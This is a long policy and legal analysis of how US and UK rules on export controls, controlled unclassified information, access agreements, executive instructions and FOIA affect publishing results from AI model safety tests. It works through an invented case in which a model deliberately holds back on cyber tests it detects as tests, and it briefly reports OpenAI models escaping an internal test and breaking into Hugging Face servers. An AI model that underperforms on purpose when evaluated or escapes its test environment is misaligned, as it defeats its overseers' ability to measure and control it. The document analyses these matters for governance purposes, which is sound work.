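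The British AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In September it did not get Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, the first time it had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The government apparently did not impose a licence requirement this time.

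The White House reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In October the minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An exporter that needs a licence can apply for one and receive an answer, but the institute had to rely on its government's influence in Washington, which a foreign university would not have.

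### A foreign student on the two-week project

Suppose the researcher in the invented case is American and works with a doctoral student from India. If the access agreement leaves them free to publish, the exclusion covers the model's tendency to hold back, the method that reveals it and the higher cyber score. The researcher can discuss all three with the student on the first day.

If the agreement lets CAISI refuse permission to publish anything about the model's hacking ability, part (c) loses the exclusion, and so may the sections of (a) and (b) that rely on the two scores. The student could probably still hear all three parts, because a score of 55 doesn't help anyone build a controlled item, and no entry on the list obviously covers disguising test exercises. But some transcripts of the 55 solved exercises may explain how to develop intrusion software, so the researcher should ask the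 university's export office before sharing the transcripts with the student.

A letter like Lutnick's would have a much larger effect. If the Commerce Department sent one about this model during the two weeks, the student would have to stop using the model at once, and so would the researcher if also a foreign national. They could still analyse the results they already had, and the letter alone would not stop them from publishing (a).

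## Controlled unclassified information and nondisclosure terms

A researcher who signs an access agreement can lose the export exemption, and the agreement can also restrict publication directly. The researcher may have promised the developer to keep results confidential, or may have received *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), the government's term for information that is sensitive but not classified. The CUI rules govern agencies and apply to people outside government almost entirely through the agreements those people sign.

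### What counts as CUI

Until 2010 each agency had its own way of handling sensitive unclassified information. President Obama's Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010) set up a single programme in place of these "ad hoc, agency-specific policies". ISOO, which also supervises classification, runs the programme. ISOO's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016) set out the detailed rules, which form Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A notice ISOO (2026) issued on 2 September treats both the order and the rules as still in force.

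Under the current text, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information has to meet two conditions:

1. The government creates or possesses it, or someone else creates or possesses it for the government or on its behalf.
2. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it.

Under the second condition, some authority has to cover the kind of information in question, though its wording can be indirect, as in a statute under which an agency "may not be required to" release something. An agency head's general power to run the agency and weigh risks doesn't count as permission. ISOO lists the approved categories in a public online registry, with the legal authority for each. Agencies may not invent others or put any other kind of control on unclassified information. An official therefore can't mark a finding as CUI just because they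 think it is dangerous.

The first condition excludes most independent research from CUI. The definition doesn't cover information that private people and organisations keep on their own systems, unless the information came from an agency or was created or held for one. If a graduate student finds a jailbreak in a public model using her own account, her finding isn't CUI, even if CAISI found the same jailbreak a week earlier and marked its report as CUI. A developer's internal test results aren't CUI in its own files, but the copy it gives to CAISI may be.

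As with classification, it can be unclear whether an outsider created something "for" an agency, and the eCFR text doesn't define the phrase. If a visiting academic's paper quotes government test questions, those questions might be CUI even if the rest of the paper isn't, because they came from the agency.

CUI comes in two kinds. Information is *CUI Basic* when the underlying law requires or permits protection but sets no handling rules, so the programme's standard rules apply. It is *CUI Specified* when the law sets its own handling rules, which can be stricter than the standard ones or just different. Those rules take priority, and the standard ones fill any gaps.

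### Which categories could fit an AI finding

The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Registry has more than a hundred categories, but apparently none specifically for AI test results. To mark such results as CUI, an official would have to use a category written for something else.

| Registry category | Main legal basis | A finding that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| General proprietary business information | Trade Secrets Act and other statutes on companies' confidential information | Unpublished details of how a developer trained a model, or its score on a test before release |
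| Information systems vulnerability information | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | An unrepaired flaw that a model found in an agency's software |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | A successful attack on a power company's equipment, if the report draws on details the company submitted under the Act |
| Export controlled research | Export control statutes and the EAR | A transcript that explains how to develop intrusion software |

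The proprietary category will probably matter most, because nearly everything about an unreleased model is commercially sensitive. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information they learn through their work, including through examinations. In a 2019 case about a records request, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that lends CAISI a secret model under a confidentiality agreement could easily meet that test for whatever it hands over.

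A developer has a lot of influence over what the government treats as CUI. The proprietary category may well apply to a score the developer keeps private, whether or not the public would be better off knowing it, but can hardly apply once the developer has published the score.

The other categories are narrower. The critical infrastructure category covers information that companies voluntarily submit for protection under the Act, so a government test of industrial equipment doesn't qualify merely because the equipment is important. The vulnerability category fits a specific flaw much better than an average score. An observation about a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, fits none of these categories well unless the developer can claim it as a business secret.

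### Marking, protection and release

Marking information as CUI has far fewer requirements than classifying it. Anyone permitted to handle such information can apply the marking if a CUI category covers it. They need no special written authority and don't have to describe any damage that disclosure would cause.

A document containing CUI must carry "CUI" or "CONTROLLED" in a banner and identify the agency responsible. The rules encourage agencies to mark individual paragraphs but require it only when the document also contains classified material. A reader can therefore receive a forty-page evaluation with a CUI banner and no indication of which sentences are sensitive. Holders must also protect information that qualifies as CUI even if nobody marked it.

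Access to CUI doesn't require a security clearance. An agency can share it with a university researcher if this furthers a "lawful Government purpose", which covers any activity the government recognises as within its legal authority. The agency can narrow the audience by adding one of the registry's approved limits, such as restricting access to federal employees or excluding foreign nationals. Officials who still have significant doubt about such a limit after consulting agency policy are supposed to leave it off.

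Computer security requirements may be a bigger obstacle. For CUI Basic, agencies must normally require a university to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a security standard with roughly a hundred requirements, including encryption, access logs and a second proof of identity at login. Agencies can't require the university to protect CUI exactly as they would on their own systems. The regulation still cites the 2015 edition of the standard, although NIST has revised it several times since. A large laboratory may have a separate computer system that complies, but a doctoral student who runs experiments on a shared departmental cluster probably doesn't.

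Agencies should lift the controls "as soon as practicable" once the information no longer needs them, but Part 2002 has no equivalent of the ten-year and 25-year periods for classified information. Part 2002 requires a date or event for ending control only "where feasible", but in its September notice ISOO tells agencies to include a date or event with all CUI. Any holder must be able to foresee and verify the event. A model's public release would qualify, since anyone can see when it happens.

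Ending control over information doesn't by itself authorise its publication. The agency can still decide separately whether to release its own report. A leak doesn't end control. People who lawfully hold CUI can challenge a marking, anonymously if they choose, and agencies may not retaliate. The agency must reply in a "timely" way and say when it expects to give an answer, but the rules set no fixed deadline. An unsatisfied challenger can take the dispute to ISOO, and then to the President through the White House budget office. The restriction stays in place until the dispute is settled.

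### The case for one system

Before the 2010 order, agencies used more than 100 different markings, and their separate practices "unnecessarily restricted information-sharing", according to *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, a UC Santa Cruz staff guide. An official who received a document with an unfamiliar marking might not have known who could see it, so the cautious choice was not to share it.

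The government has a reasonably strong case for using one system. With a single marking and a public list of categories, recipients can learn one set of rules, and agencies can't restrict a document just by making up a label. The ISOO notice adds that computer attacks, foreign spying and unauthorised disclosures call for consistent protection. Those threats are a reason to protect information well once an agency has decided to control it, but they don't help much in deciding how much to control.

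Agencies have been slow to put the rules into practice. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that parts of the department were not effectively checking whether staff marked documents and emails as required. Almost sixteen years after the executive order, ISOO was still reminding agencies that they needed a programme and listing what it must include. Nobody seems to know how much information agencies mark as CUI unnecessarily. Part 2002 defines misuse to include marking information that doesn't qualify, and it forbids using the label to hide negligence or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't report errors in documents they never see.

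Officials also now seem to think of CUI as closer to classified information. When ISOO (2026) merged its two series of notices in June, it explained that agencies must consider both kinds of information "as having national security implications". This could make a nervous official at a testing centre more inclined to use the CUI label, even though it doesn't change the definition.

### What is public about the access agreements

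Outside government, the terms of an agreement usually determine whether a researcher can publish. Before testing an unreleased model, a researcher needs to know who will own the results, who may read a draft, how long the review can take and whether anyone can refuse permission to publish. None of these terms appears to be public for the American agreements with developers.

NIST did not release the text of the agreements it announced in May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST says the agreements support sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". For the newer voluntary framework, a White House order, EO 14409, calls only for "appropriate" nondisclosure requirements. Bot Mutiny's *White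 House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the government withheld every record it had found on that framework.

NIST signed the first two agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and planned to work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. In September 2025, it announced that joint American and British testing had found security issues in both companies' systems, and it referred readers to the companies' own blogs for details of the improvements. The companies may have had a contractual right to publish first, or the arrangement may just have been convenient, since they had made the repairs.

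Britain has published more, but no binding confidentiality terms. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* proposes a new programme for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute, and possible joint safety research. Because the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", any binding confidentiality terms between OpenAI and the institute must be in another document. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* similarly promises more exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is speeding up.

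Even the existence of a test may be confidential. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Neither government appears to have published standard terms for outside researchers who test models. The nearest British document is the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) between the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, and the government's AI regulation policy team. It covers policy work rather than access to models, but it contains a sanction that would be easy to copy. A serious breach by either side ends or suspends the arrangement without notice.

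Terms can vary widely even among ordinary research contracts. Universities commonly give a sponsor a month or two to review a paper and remove the sponsor's confidential information. A standard Defense Department clause has long required contractors to get approval before releasing any unclassified information about the contract, except for work the department has agreed is fundamental research. A visiting researcher might get the first kind of term if CAISI pays for the visit and the second if the Pentagon does.

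Part 2002 forbids agencies to use agreements to restrict the handling of CUI more than the programme allows, and they can't control other unclassified information at all. There is a decent argument that CAISI therefore may not demand a general veto over unclassified findings merely because it wants one, but the rules give researchers no right they could enforce in court. These limits don't apply to developers. A developer can refuse to lend its model to anyone who won't sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the government can leave it to the developer to impose secrecy terms.

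### Cooperative research agreements and the five-year rule

CAISI can also use a *cooperative research and development agreement* (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. Both can contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but only the partner can contribute money. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a CRADA. It is unclear whether any of its agreements with the five large developers are, because a memorandum of understanding can stand alone or accompany a CRADA.

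The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act protects two kinds of information in cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The agency may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that the partner brings to the project, and the law sets no time limit on this protection. If the joint research produces information that would have been a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the partner supplied it, the agency may protect it for up to five years after its development and can refuse public requests for it during that time.

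The second provision matters for AI testing because legal protection for business secrets applies most clearly to information that a company hands over. When government staff discover a weakness in a company's model, that information didn't come from the company in the ordinary sense, and the company may not have known about it. Under a CRADA, officials can instead ask whether the company would have kept the information confidential if it had found the weakness itself, and the answer will usually be yes.

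Under the law, the agency "may" give this protection for up to five years, so the parties can agree on six months or none at all. The provision covers what the agency discloses. It doesn't by itself restrict the partner, whose duties depend on the agreement, or someone who makes the same discovery independently. The parties can also negotiate ownership. The laboratory can promise the partner rights in inventions that laboratory employees make during the project, though the government normally keeps a licence to use them.

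This arrangement is attractive to companies, and it probably allows some tests that would not happen otherwise. A developer might decline to join a voluntary scheme if it expected every embarrassing result to appear in the newspapers. But a result from early 2027 could stay out of public view until early 2032. By then, few people will be using the model, and alignment researchers will have either learned about the problem some other way or worked without knowing about it.

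### What a breach would cost

Unauthorised disclosure of national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act, but no general criminal law punishes the disclosure of CUI. Under Part 2002, any penalties come from the law that underlies the CUI category, and agencies can discipline their own staff where they already have that power. ISOO's notice binds members of the public only as far as a law, regulation or contract makes it binding.

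A CAISI employee who publishes a developer's confidential test score may face more serious consequences than a visiting academic who does the same. Under the Trade Secrets Act, the employee can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose the job if convicted. The Act does not normally cover the academic, who could still lose access to the model, have a contract or grant ended, or be sued by the developer. Stealing trade secrets is a separate federal crime that requires an intention to benefit someone economically at the owner's expense, which would be hard to prove against a person who published a safety finding without being paid.

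Universities can be liable even when no information leaks. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence and NASA contracts. Such settlements give university lawyers a good reason to turn down projects involving CUI, or to impose stricter rules on them than the government requires.

Someone who has signed no agreement is in a much better position. Agencies should make an agreement before sharing CUI whenever feasible. If they can't, they must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting the information, which doesn't create a legal duty. A CUI marking also doesn't determine whether a disclosure is lawful under whistleblower law, so an employee who reports a concealed safety problem through a protected channel keeps whatever protection that law provides.

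Losing access to unreleased models is probably the most effective sanction for many alignment researchers, although it is the mildest on paper. A handful of companies control the models they most want to study. A researcher who publishes over one company's objections may win the legal argument but never again get access to an unreleased model.

### The two-week visit under both routes

If CAISI only introduced the researcher to the developer, and the researcher worked on university computers with no government material, none of the three findings is CUI. CAISI could mark its own copy of the draft, but this wouldn't restrict the researcher's copy.

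The answer changes if the researcher owed CAISI a report, because all three findings were then created for an agency. Each still needs a category in the registry. Part (c), the score of 55, is the easiest to place, because the developer will probably regard the hacking ability of an unreleased model as confidential business information. Part (b), the comparison of disguised with undisguised exercises, doesn't obviously fit any category, although the researcher may have to remove examples that came from a controlled set of test questions. Part (a), that the model holds back when it detects a test, depends on whether a company's interest in hiding a defect makes the defect a business secret. Officials who want to keep the developer's cooperation may not examine that question closely. If the visit took place under a CRADA, CAISI could much more easily withhold its own account of (a) and (c),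 for up to five years.

A contract with the developer could restrict more than CUI does, depending largely on how it defines "confidential information". Suppose the researcher agreed to keep such information secret and to give the company 30 days to read the paper. If the definition covers only documents and code that the company supplied, the researcher can publish all three findings after the 30 days. If it includes everything the model writes, the researcher can still describe the method but can't publish the passages of written reasoning that show the model was holding back on purpose. Without them, a sceptical reader could attribute the gap between 30 and 55 to clearer wording. If the company also has a veto, it can block the whole paper, including the method, which would work just as well on its competitors' models.

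## Withholding results by instruction, without classifying them

A government can also withhold test results without using any of the rules described so far, by having senior officials tell the testers not to publish them. Unlike a classification order, such an instruction doesn't have to describe the damage that disclosure would cause or set an end date. No law appears to require the American testing centre to report its findings. Its reports stopped in 2026, and no order classifying them is known.

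### How the reports stopped

The Commerce Department announced CAISI's latest testing agreements on 5 May 2026, and by the following Monday the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal is well established because Reuters checked the site directly, but neither the department nor the White House explained it. The removal hid very little, since other outlets had already reported the announcement's contents.

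In June, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that also ran in the Hindustan Times, gave an explanation. People familiar with the matter said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had also told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, the June order on testing frontier models. The centre was still evaluating models internally.

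All the sources for the instruction are anonymous, and nobody has published a written version. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work, but her statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The motive is also uncertain. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and others were upset that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The halt may therefore have been as much about control of the testing as about the danger of any particular report.

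If the halt was meant to last only while agencies carried out the order, it should have been short. The order gave them 60 days, and on 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the testing framework was finished. The official would not describe it, saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit described below, quotes the remark from Axios.

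The reports did not resume. AP reported that members of Congress began asking in August why they had stopped, but it mentioned no answer. In November AP stated as fact that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. This is better evidence of the halt than the June report, but not of who ordered it. The informal reporting to the White House is less certain because only anonymous sources described it. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre.

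The halt probably blocked more reports on Chinese models than on American ones, since most of the evaluations CAISI had published were of DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download and test those models, and no American company's secrets are at stake. Withholding these reports is the hardest to justify, but the instruction reportedly covered all the centre's model assessments.

Congress may have more success in 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Committee chairs can subpoena documents, and an agency can't use freedom of information exemptions to refuse them. The agency could still claim executive privilege, and such disputes often last months.

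### The suit over the testing framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who gets no proper answer can sue.

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government, sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the export control bureau BIS. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that began in July.

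Protect Democracy asked for fast treatment because each new model goes through a review whose rules the public can't see. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days. BIS and the Treasury did not answer the request for fast treatment within the ten days the law allows. The group sued on 1 September.

About two weeks later, the group had received 132 pages from the science office. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described them as almost entirely redacted. They showed little except that the office's director and the US Chief Technology Officer had taken part in the discussions.

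On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request from six categories of record to four. This did not produce the documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite the September agreement, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. An agreement of this kind usually settles what an agency will search for and when it will answer, and leaves the agency free to claim exemptions. The government's list of what it withheld, as Bot Mutiny summarised it, contains the following:

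| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The finished framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

None of these records is a test result, so even if Protect Democracy wins everything it asked for, the public will learn only how the reviews work. The group had said that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or for the threshold at which a model becomes "covered".

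### The four exemptions

**Exemption 1** covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The government now claims it for the framework, although an official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, only part of the text may be classified, or officials may have classified it after the request arrived, as the rules sometimes allow.

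According to Bot Mutiny, the government's letter refers to "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret, so the classification level is unclear. Protect Democracy alleges that the government gave the framework to selected AI companies. If their uncleared staff received it by ordinary email, the claim that it is classified will be hard to defend.

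**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The Department of Justice keeps a list of the statutes courts have accepted and the type of information each one protects. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with it. A company's report of an attack on its network would clearly qualify. A seven-page policy that the government wrote itself seems less likely to qualify, unless it reproduces something a company sent in.

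**Exemption 4** protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A company would want to keep its customer list private, but the messages also record which organisations the government cleared for early access, and that is partly the government's own decision.

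**Exemption 5** protects communications within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision. The May draft of the executive order fits that description well. The framework, however, is a finished document, and in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not let an agency withhold the policy it applies. If the government gave the framework to companies, it may not count as an internal communication.

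The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications under Exemption 5, which can protect final documents as well as drafts. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on development aid because the government had distributed it too widely within the agencies to treat it as a confidential message between a president and his advisers. Protect Democracy sued in the same federal district. Another judge would not have to follow that ruling, but the facts look similar if the framework really is unclassified.

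### How a court reviews a refusal

The judge decides afresh whether an exemption applies, and the agency has to prove that it does. Since the requester can't see the records, the agency supplies a *Vaughn index*, a list that describes each record and gives the reason for withholding it. Officials usually add sworn statements. If these are too vague, the judge can order better ones or read the records privately.

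Two further rules help the requester. Even when an exemption applies, the agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. It must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. ONCD claims that nothing in the 60 pages is separable, which is surprising because the framework presumably contains definitions, deadlines and contact procedures alongside anything sensitive.

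Under FOIA's Exemption 1, judges normally accept an agency's explanation of the harm from disclosure if it is logical and plausible, because they doubt their own ability to predict what a foreign government could do with a document. FOIA Advisor noted a recent case in which the court accepted an agency's search for text that could be released separately and rejected the requester's reading of the secrecy provision in the Export Control Reform Act.

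No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions in the Protect Democracy case. A judge would probably leave most of the partner messages secret and examine the framework more closely. An appeal could add a year or more, by which time developers will have released several more generations of models.

Someone could also use FOIA to ask the centre for the assessments it has stopped publishing, because an unpublished report is still an agency record. For an unreleased American model, Exemption 4 would probably defeat the request. For a Chinese model that anyone can download, the agency obtained nothing in confidence, so it would need another ground for refusing. It might argue that the report is an unfinished draft under Exemption 5, but that argument is weak if the report was ready to publish when the instruction came.

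### The arguments for and against withholding

A columnist at Semafor partly defended the secrecy around the framework. He conceded that nobody approves drugs or cars by secret tests, but he thought the government had little to hide because the science of testing models is so young, which he compared to aviation in the 1920s. In his view, the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on learning what new models can do. That knowledge could help in offensive and defensive cyber operations, and a government would want to keep it private anyway.

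The point about cyber operations is a good reason to withhold some findings, but not the definition of a covered model. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, publishing the transcript before the flaw is fixed would help attackers exploit it.

The argument for withholding results because the methods are immature is weaker, since scientists usually improve poor methods by showing them to other scientists. It has some merit for scores, because government endorsement of an unreliable test could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe. Stating the report's limits in the report itself can address much of that risk.

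Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the framework in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He argued that a government evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, and that a secret one can't do this because outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. Whether the government approves a model or blocks it, people who suspect favouritism can't check. Londoño accepted that some details should stay secret, but wanted the restrictions on them to be narrow and the definitions and criteria to be published.

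His position has wide support. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. CBS News reported that the rules don't require the administration or the companies to publish the results of a review, or even to say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell whether that means the reviewers found problems or found none.

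Another possible reason for secrecy is that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. This is a serious problem for test questions. But Protect Democracy alleges that developers already have the framework. If so, this risk doesn't justify hiding it from the public, because the developers are the ones with a reason to cheat.

The complaint also gives an example of faster disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators it had invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts on the same day. A publicly known incident creates more pressure to publish than a routine test does, but the example suggests that detailed findings about dangerous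 behaviour can sometimes be released quickly.

### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute continued to publish, and in 2026 it released evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, both made by American companies. It has become more open about naming models since May 2024, when it published a set of results that identified five models only by colours. It has also released for free Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests, so other researchers can reuse part of its method.

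In February 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It would publish only some results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. A reader of its reports therefore can't know how many evaluations stayed private, or whether those had worse results.

The British practice is still much closer to what Londoño wants, because the institute can publish a result while withholding the parts that would help an attacker. The American centre used to do the same. In November and December 2024, the two institutes jointly published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports are fair evidence that an unclassified account of a pre-release test is possible, although the models of 2024 were far less capable of hacking.

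Britain's freedom of information law has exemptions for national security and commercial interests. Under both exemptions, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy. American law has no such balancing test for properly classified records or confidential business information. A British requester therefore has an extra argument, though not necessarily a better chance of getting a sensitive document.

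An American instruction to stop publishing does not bind the British institute, so the public may learn about an American model from a British report. But the institute depends on American companies for access, and the White House interfered with that access once, in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it is still unclear whether the unpublished framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could limit what the institute publishes by limiting what it can test.

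### Whom an instruction binds

An instruction from the White House or the Commerce Department binds the officials who work there. An employee who publishes a report against instructions can be disciplined or dismissed. The employee has little constitutional protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not cover what public employees say as part of their official duties.

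Whistleblower law protects federal employees more when they disclose information withheld by instruction than when they disclose classified information. They may disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a substantial and specific danger to public safety, unless it is classified or a law specifically forbids its disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was cutting patrols on flights at risk of hijacking. The agency's regulations forbade the disclosure, but the Court held that only a statute could remove the protection. An unwritten order to a testing centre has less legal weight than a regulation.

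In 2012, Congress added a more specific protection for employees who reveal that someone is suppressing research or technical information. They must reasonably believe that the suppression will break a law or cause a serious harm, such as a danger to public safety. This could cover a tester who reports that officials suppressed a finding about a dangerous model.

The Trade Secrets Act, however, is a statute, so it could well remove the protection if the finding contains a developer's confidential information, as most findings about unreleased models do. An employee would have to judge all this in advance and could lose their job if they got it wrong.

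People outside the government don't have to obey the instruction. A university researcher who tests a public model can still publish after the centre stops publishing, and so can a company that evaluates models under a contract with the developer. The instruction doesn't directly apply to guest researchers and contractors either, but their agreements may require the centre's approval to publish, and officials who have been told to publish nothing are unlikely to give it.

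### The halt and the two-week visit

Suppose that in the invented case CAISI only introduced the researcher to the developer, and the researcher signed nothing about publication. The halt then has no legal effect on the paper, so the researcher can publish the model's tendency to hold back, the method that revealed it and the score of 55. But CAISI's staff could not release their own account, and any who had helped with the experiment would probably have to take their names off the paper. Other scientists would have to rely on the researcher's account, because they can't use the model to check the result.

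If the centre had hired the researcher for the two weeks, the instruction to publish no assessments would cover all three parts. Most of the other rules hardly apply to part (b), the method, because it is neither dangerous nor anyone's business secret. The instruction applies regardless of content, so it would block publication of the method along with the score. Officials could quickly make an exception for (b), but no rule requires them to consider one.

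A journalist who heard about the visit could request the centre's copy of the report under FOIA. The centre would probably withhold part (c) as the developer's confidential information and might withhold (a) on the same ground. It would struggle to find an exemption for (b) if the report was final. The journalist might therefore receive a description of how to detect a model that holds back, with the passages on whether this model did so redacted.

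## Whether Congress could make AI research secret by law

Apart from the nuclear rules, nothing described so far clearly allows the US government to stop a researcher from publishing if she has signed no agreement, taken no government money and applied for no patent. Congress could try to change this with a law that makes certain AI research secret, whoever does it. The main obstacle is the First Amendment, which bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech".

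### The proposals

Three recent papers discuss restricting AI research by law, and Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote all of them. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone soon builds AI much more capable than people. Together the papers describe in some detail how such a law might work, though none of them is a bill.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress would give certain agencies the power to classify AI research, including work done in universities and companies. Researchers could publish their findings only after the government declassified them. The reasoning is that controls on chips and finished models don't cover the underlying science, such as better algorithms, just as controls on fissile material don't cover nuclear physics.

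The scheme would cover "sensitive" AI research, a term Mark and Scher don't define, though they mostly seem to mean discoveries that help people build more capable models. They describe no exemption for safety work. The Atomic Energy Act lists the subjects it covers, but an agency that could decide for itself what counts as sensitive might well include a paper on how models deceive their testers.

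Under the more specific draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training them outside monitored data centres, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would label this research either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

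Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main argument for it is that limits on computing would stop working unless research also slowed down. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run at the lower threshold could then produce a model as capable as the largest one the treaty would allow today. Sixteen high-end chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish that run in about a week.

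The treaty doesn't expressly exempt alignment research. The international body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, but only for training runs, not publications. Most alignment papers would probably be lawful anyway, because the treaty restricts only work that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. But the treaty leaves open how to treat research that makes models both safer and more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. This gap is odd, since one suggested condition for ending the halt is that alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for years.

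*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers and sting operations. Under two of them, "high-risk" organisations and researchers would register their research plans in advance and submit their results for review before publishing. The reviewers might include officials from other countries in the agreement, so Chinese officials, for example, could review an American academic's draft.

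Researchers would count as high-risk if their legitimate work resembled the banned kind, or if they had the skills and resources to do banned work. Many alignment researchers at the large AI companies fit this description. Scher takes no position on which research to ban, or therefore on whether safety work would be exempt. Even exempt work might need review, because someone has to read a paper to confirm that it is exempt. He warns that officials could misuse these powers to suppress legitimate research.

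Scher also cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight high-end chips provide. Inspectors could not reliably find such small clusters, so a ban would have to rely heavily on watching people and reading their papers.

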